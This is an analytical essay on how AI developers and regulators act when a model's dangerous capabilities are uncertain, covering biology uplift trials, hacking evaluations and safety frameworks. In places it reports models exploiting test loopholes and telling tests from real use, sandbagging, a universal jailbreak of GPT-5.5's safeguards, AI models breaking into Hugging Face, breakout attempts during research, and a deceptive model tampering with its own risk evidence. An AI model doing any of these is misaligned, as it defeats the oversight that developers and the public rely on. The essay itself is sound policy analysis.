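GPT-2 is easier to judge than later cases because OpenAI's main precaution was delay. After November anyone could download the full model, which did not refuse requests. The lack of obvious harm afterwards is fair evidence that this model was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was wrong in February, because the company had warned only that misuse was possible. The general worry proved justified. Bengio and colleagues report that people now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, although systematic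 data on how often they do so are limited.

### Two precautionary verdicts on biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological capability. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, both companies and Google acted because they could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice make a weapon. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to have shown that its model could do so.

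Anthropic based its decision partly on small trials of uplift, meaning how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that these trials found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

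Companies could once cite standard biology tests on which their models did worse than experts, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who helped run a later laboratory trial. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies could no longer use low scores as evidence that a model could not guide a novice through an experiment, although a high score does not prove that it can.

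### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest public test of this question took place that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Both groups worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

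The tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Active Site wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gave it "some confidence there was not a large effect".

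The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

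This pooled estimate deserves less weight than the main result, because the researchers added it after seeing that few people had finished the core tasks. It implies that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, although slightly fewer people completed them with AI than without it. The model uses information from every task, so the AI group's better results on other tasks raised the estimate.

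### Whether the trial shows that the ratings were wrong

The trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's verdict because it included Claude Opus 4 and was run with safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) turned off. Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT agent, but they list several other OpenAI models from the same period.

The results don't confirm either rating, but they don't refute them, because the companies had said only that they could not rule out meaningful help, and the interval for a typical task still includes more than a doubling of success. Few people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

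Suppose an assessor had given a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks and a 70% chance that it had no effect. Nine people completed them, four of whom had AI. This split is about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubles the odds as if it has no effect, so the 30% falls to about 15%. If the assessor had suspected a tripling instead, the probability would fall to about 7%. A developer who considers safeguards worthwhile when the probability is above 10% would keep them at 15% but not at 7%. The AI group's better results on other measures would raise both probabilities somewhat.

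The participants may also have been a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. They had four hours of training in using AI and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of an experiment. But participants who used the models more did not do better on the cell-growing task, so using AI more might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

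The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate steps into one project. An attacker would have to do all three, possibly with help from AI.

The trial is therefore more useful for a central estimate than for a pessimistic one. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. The post for METR says that the results led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

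### Larger effects on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a study of 57 novices who did biology tasks entirely on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4.

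On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. Experts without AI scored 22%. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests the novices got less help than the models could have given.

This study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial. Both used models from 2025, so the difference can't be due to newer models. The kind of work probably matters more. A novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot, but in the laboratory must still carry out the experiment and notice when something goes wrong. This study's sample was also small, with only ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks.

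AI did not help on the study's longest virology task, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without. All participants already had the scientific paper describing the method, so AI could not help by finding it. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is only weak evidence that AI could not help with such a task.

### Bad advice from the models

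Many people took the laboratory trial as proof that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from lab work. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND of what had gone wrong. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method of joining them before starting lab work.

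| Stage of the DNA task | Participants with AI |
|---|---|
| Joined the AI group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original study counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate may be too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab.

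Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. This makes the trial a worse guide to current models, but only another trial could show whether novices would follow the better advice successfully. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The five people who completed the core tasks without AI show that some novices can acquire such skills in eight weeks.

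### Why tests and real use disagree

The difference between how a model performs in tests and in real use is sometimes called the evaluation gap. Bengio and colleagues write that tests before deployment have become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and more often exploit loopholes in tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

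Tests can also overstate how useful a model is. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged" because a model may answer expert-level science questions yet fail to recover from a basic error in a long task. Such a model could do very well on short biology questions and still be a poor assistant over eight weeks in a laboratory.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks had become too easy to measure progress in new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. A developer that looked only at the average score could miss these gains because the easy tasks would dilute them.

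### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. AISI tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and estimated that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version later did so in six of ten. The newer version may be better, but if the two were equally good, it would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time.

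Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that it could also complete the 32-step attack and appeared about as capable as Mythos Preview, or slightly less so.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, suggested that Anthropic's warnings were "fear-based marketing" and compared them to announcing a bomb and then selling people shelters. His accusation is about Anthropic's motives, so it doesn't contradict AISI's results on the model's capability. Anthropic could have exaggerated the danger for commercial reasons and still been right that the model was unusually good at hacking.

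GPT-5.5 supports Anthropic's estimate of Mythos Preview's capability because it showed that a second company had reached a similar level. It also weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview, since the public soon had access to a comparable model. Restricting access had a drawback for defenders too. According to Transformer, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview while CISA, the agency responsible for protecting American civilian networks, reportedly had no access.

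OpenAI relied on safeguards that made GPT-5.5 refuse risky hacking requests from ordinary users but allow some of them for people it had vetted. In six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards for any forbidden request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version. An absence of known attacks with GPT-5.5 could therefore mean that the repaired safeguards worked, that few attackers tried, or that the simulation made the model look more dangerous than it was.

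Later events support taking models' hacking ability seriously. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a real company rather than a simulated target. The break-in makes it harder to argue that success in simulations is irrelevant to real networks, though it doesn't show that every warning about Mythos Preview was justified.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking capability. On 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level and rated it Critical. By contrast, more than a year after the precautionary biology ratings, outsiders still cannot say whether those ratings were correct. Testers can run hacking attempts in software at any time, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks and many volunteers.

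Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in later tests by both Irregular and AISI. These tests are more informative than the change in OpenAI's wording. OpenAI made both judgements, so the change is not independent evidence that its first warning was right.

Given these results, OpenAI's August warning probably had some basis. But AISI's simulated network had no human defenders, so the results do not show that Astra met every part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, and that rating could still have been too high.

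### What a year without harm can show

If nobody causes serious harm with a model, critics may conclude that its developer overestimated the danger. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm people would have caused with the model if it had no safeguards.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a dangerous ability. Without the ability, the model would cause no serious incidents. If it has the ability but no safeguards, it would have either a 10% chance of causing an incident in a year or an average of three incidents a year. In both cases, safeguards would stop nine incidents out of ten. The table gives the probability, after a year with no incidents, that the model has the ability.

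| Expected harm without safeguards | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an incident a year | 47% | 50% |
| Three incidents a year on average | 5% | 43% |

A year without incidents is strong evidence only when harm would have been frequent and nothing was preventing it. GPT-2 came close to meeting both conditions after its full release, because anyone could have used it to produce spam. A biological attack would be rare even if a model made it easier, so the absence of one is almost no evidence for or against the 2025 ratings, with or without safeguards. Hacking attempts are more common, but the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and later models make their absence harder to interpret.

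A year without attacks is stronger evidence about a model's capabilities when its safeguards are weak. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. If the safeguards were that weak, they could explain only a little of the absence of attacks. But the participants were answering test questions, which safeguards may block less often than direct requests for help with a weapon.

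Serious harm would be more informative than its absence, especially if investigators could show that the attacker had depended on the model. But assessors cannot wait for an attack to check their verdicts. A company that credits its safeguards for every year without serious harm would be repeating a mistake of the intelligence analysts who took Iraq's apparent lack of weapons as proof that it was hiding them. The company should say in advance what evidence would lead it to lower its rating.

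### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct evidence about biology would come from repeating the laboratory trial with current models and more people. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than four times as many as the first trial had. A longer trial might need fewer, because more participants would have time to finish.

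The first trial cost $1.9 million. According to the post for METR, finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money, and adding another model to an existing trial is relatively easy. The post proposes running such trials about every six months. Developers could release a model based on faster tests, then tighten its safeguards if a trial found more uplift than expected. This would not work for a model with published weights, or where a few months of extra risk would be unacceptable.

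A new trial could include three groups: one using only the internet, one using a model without safeguards, and one using the version on sale. The difference between the first two groups would measure the model's capability, and the difference between the last two would measure how much the safeguards reduced it. A trial with only the first and third groups could not show whether a small effect came from a weak model or from strong safeguards.

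People with some laboratory training need separate trials because they may be better than novices at recognising bad advice and may need help with fewer steps. According to the post for METR, trials with teams of experts would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success on new research is hard to define.

Even a precise measure of uplift would need interpreting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A company could use such forecasts to decide before a trial which results would justify strengthening or relaxing safeguards.

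Developers could let independent investigators study the hacking requests their safeguards had blocked. Investigators would need to know how many came from serious attackers, whether those attackers got what they wanted elsewhere, and whether they went on to carry out an attack. A count of all blocked requests would include requests from students, security professionals and curious users, so it would exaggerate the number of attacks prevented.

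Open-weight models may eventually provide a natural experiment. Once one matches the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, attackers will be able to use that ability without a company monitoring them or blocking their requests. A sharp rise in successful attacks, many of them traced to the model, would support Anthropic's concern. Without such a rise, the evidence would be less clear, because defenders would have had months to repair flaws, in some cases with the help of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted.

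## How safety frameworks and laws treat uncertain capability

Developers usually have to decide what to do with a model long before this kind of evidence exists. Many have therefore specified in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published such a safety framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks are voluntary, but California and the European Union now have rules that refer to them. Tests seldom give a clear answer, so a framework's practical effect depends largely on what staff must do when they can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

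### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that has reached High, and during development for a model that has reached Critical, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Testers of OpenAI's models are supposed to estimate the most that an attacker could get from a model. They use the strongest settings, the best harness they have and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, they may also retrain the model, as its researchers did with gpt-oss. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and methods keep improving. It promises to account for this uncertainty but doesn't say how much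 to add to the estimate.

For each automated test, staff choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and either decides whether the model is over the threshold or asks for slower research, such as a laboratory trial. The committee also uses "holistic judgment", so two committees could reach different verdicts from the same scores. Any safety margin is in the warning scores that staff choose, which outsiders may not know. METR complained about this in the case of the biology thresholds for gpt-oss.

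OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. It also requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach the Critical threshold. These clauses allow precautionary ratings, but "likely" normally means a probability above 50%. OpenAI was more cautious than this wording requires when it rated ChatGPT agent High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

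If a model sandbags, testers must either overcome the problem or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored otherwise. The framework has no formula for this bound. Two candidates would be the score of a copy retrained on the task and the score of the strongest comparable model.

OpenAI applied the clause about forecasts to GPT-6 Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited "preliminary evidence" that the model might be Critical as one reason for strengthening controls at every stage of training. The formal rating followed two weeks later. Under the 2025 text, a model is Critical at hacking if it can, without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal.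 The summary in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* omits the requirement about every severity and says that the model needs no person "guiding each step", which could still allow some human help. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the 2025 test or a looser one.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

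By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research the models have no live access to the internet, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out. Isolating the models makes the company less dependent on an accurate capability estimate, because it also protects against abilities that testers have missed. But a failed breakout is itself a test result, and it shows only that those models did not escape in the attempts they had.

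### Anthropic's numerical margin and its replacement

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a numerical margin. Tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much "effective compute" to reach a threshold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so using three times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient increases it ninefold.

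The company had trouble applying this margin. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that no available technique could predict such a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. One round of testing had also finished three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

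The pace of progress determines whether a six-month interval is short enough. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example Anthropic uses in its current policy. It then grows threefold in six months, which is within a sixfold buffer. If the pace doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months. A model could then pass one round of tests and cross the threshold before the next. To stay within the buffer, Anthropic would have to test at least every 4.9 months. For 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

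Anthropic replaced the number with a judgement. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could "deploy or store" a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Because the rule covered storage, it also applied to models that nobody outside the company would use.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

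Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. It recommends that a developer of a sufficiently capable model "should make a strong argument" that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

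The new policy also changes what Anthropic has to estimate. The old rule concerned a model's distance from a threshold, while the new Risk Reports cover overall risk, including the effect of safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes it a main claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger among its limitations. The claim is a central estimate, so a reader who wants a pessimistic one has to decide how much to allow for that possibility.

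Anthropic plans to keep or improve its present safeguards against models helping with known biological and chemical weapons. An uncertain test result then matters less, because the safeguards are already in place whichever side of the threshold a new model is on.

### A threshold that counts expected progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers models that do not exist yet. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold met if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would have had without much help from AI, and automation was plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

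The two conditions require different levels of evidence. Anthropic has to expect the doubling, which suggests a central estimate, but automation only has to be a plausible cause. The baseline for the doubling is the higher of the rate the company would have expected and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If the expected rate were 15 points a year on an index and the fastest were 18, the threshold would be 36 points a year instead of 30.

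On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

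Counting expected progress lets a developer prepare before the dangerous model exists. It also makes the verdict hard to check, since nobody can test a future model, and forecasters have often misjudged the pace of AI. But a developer that waits for direct evidence can recognize too late that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. If they had, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months late. The review also shows that a model can cross a threshold meant as an early warning while the danger is still low.

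OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research, Critical, is much further away. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, is well below a factor of five. A company could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold and far short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, applies to a model as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching it obliges OpenAI to tighten security but not to halt development.

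### Warning levels and comparisons with older models

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on early-warning tests. The company sets each test's alert level far enough below the critical level that a model should trigger the alert before it could reach the critical level between two rounds of testing. As with Anthropic's buffer, this margin should depend on how often the company tests and how quickly its models are improving.

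Most models never need such a close examination. The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's own association, and its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members use less demanding assessments first. A developer may start by comparing the new model with one it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can treat it as safe too. Otherwise, the developer tests whether the model removes particular bottlenecks, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. If it does, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or simulate the whole threat, with people attempting the steps with and without the model's help.

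Comparing a new model with an older one is reliable only if the older model was assessed correctly. If testers cleared the old model after weak elicitation, they may repeat the mistake with the new one. Using the same weak harness for both does not solve this, because newer models can gain more from better elicitation, as AISI found with larger token budgets. The Forum advises developers to check whether a low score comes from refusals or sandbagging. It also recommends testing for new kinds of ability, such as help with laboratory work, even when a model has modest scores on general tests.

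### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The Code covers uncertain capability more directly than the company policies do. Under the Code, testers should elicit capabilities as well as realistic attackers could and guard against sandbagging. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The Code does not set the size of the margin. The Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, so it mostly does not cover unreleased models.

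California's SB 53 does apply to such models. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the risks from using models internally, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least 100,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less or write more vaguely. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

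Legal requirements have already widened the range of risks OpenAI covers in writing. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, while the Preparedness Framework leaves out persuasion because it does not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

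The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Estimate required | Margin | Burden of proof | Retesting | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | The most an attacker could elicit | No figure | An internal committee judges capability; above High, staff must show that safeguards suffice | For new frontier models and significant changes in use | Yes, for agents that advance the frontier and for any Critical model |
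| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Distance from a threshold | Sixfold at first, then "sufficiently far" | Anthropic must find the model far enough away | Every three months, then every six | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall risk; for AI research, observed or expected pace | No figure | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the industry | Through Risk Reports, with updates on individual models | Yes |
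| EU Code of Practice | Probability and severity of harm | Required, but no figure | The developer must justify its assessment to the AI Office | At trigger points that the developer sets | Mostly only if meant for the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | The developer must publish a framework and follow it | Summaries of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes |

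None of these rules specifies a percentile or an acceptable probability of error, so two developers could comply with the same rule while one acts on its median estimate of a model's capabilities and the other on its 95th percentile estimate.

### Whether a developer should have to prove that an ability is absent

Some people think a developer should have to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability before using or releasing it, because the developer knows the model best and profits from it. If outsiders had to prove the danger instead, they would need access that only the developer can give, and weak testing would benefit the developer.

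Critics reply that nobody can prove an ability absent, because a test score is only a lower bound. The rule would then amount to a ban if a strict regulator rejected every application, or a formality if a lenient one accepted any set of tests that the model failed. The doubts about current tests in the Singapore Consensus lend this objection some support.

A regulator could avoid both outcomes by setting a probability threshold instead of asking for proof. For example, it could let a developer go without extra safeguards if the chance of a dangerous ability is below 5%. In the earlier example, failing a test with an 80% detection rate lowered this chance from 50% to 17%. If the model also fails a second, independent test with the same detection rate, the chance falls to about 4% and the developer doesn't need the extra safeguards. If both tests use the same poor harness and so miss the same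 abilities, the second adds little and the chance stays near 17%. The developer would therefore have a reason to run different kinds of test. This approach only works if testers know the detection rates, which they seldom do.

The companies have mostly shifted from arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities to arguing that its safeguards are adequate. Once OpenAI accepts that a model is High, its staff must show that the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's "strong argument" can also rest on safeguards. Safeguards are easier to examine because testers can attack them directly and the developer can fix the flaws they find. But failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that there is none, just as failing to find a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

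It also matters when the burden applies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". Taken literally, this would let a developer proceed until there was a warning sign. The legislation he proposes is stricter. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, it would require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block internal use as well as commercial release.

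OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm this, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company. This requires OpenAI to judge another company's model, which is harder than judging its own. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

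A framework sets no burden of proof for abilities it leaves out. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named dangers that someone can measure. OpenAI keeps a second list for abilities that it cannot yet measure well or that do not meet its other criteria, such as sandbagging and acting for long periods without direction. It mostly promises research on these. The untested abilities that OpenAI's chief scientist expects could be on neither list.

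### Developers as judges of their own evidence

Under almost all these rules, the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although a board committee oversees them. The company invites outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

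These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. Their standard is also demanding for a young industry, since nuclear engineers had decades of experiments behind their rules. But inexperience explains only part of the shortfall, because a company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

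Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. It writes in its policy that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are adequate. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said of METR's work that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture, according to ETV Bharat. METR published its disagreement about the threshold after reviewing the August report, which suggests that such reviews can be more than a formality. Anthropic still had the right to remove non-public information from the review.

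Giving regulators the power to block a model would address the criticism more fully, but they would need staff who could judge a technical argument as well as the developer can.

Anthropic also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments. A model capable of deception could then tamper with the evidence about itself, so the company recommends very high standards of evidence at that stage. Its August report already includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may catch errors in the reasoning, but it does little to show whether Claude is hiding an ability.
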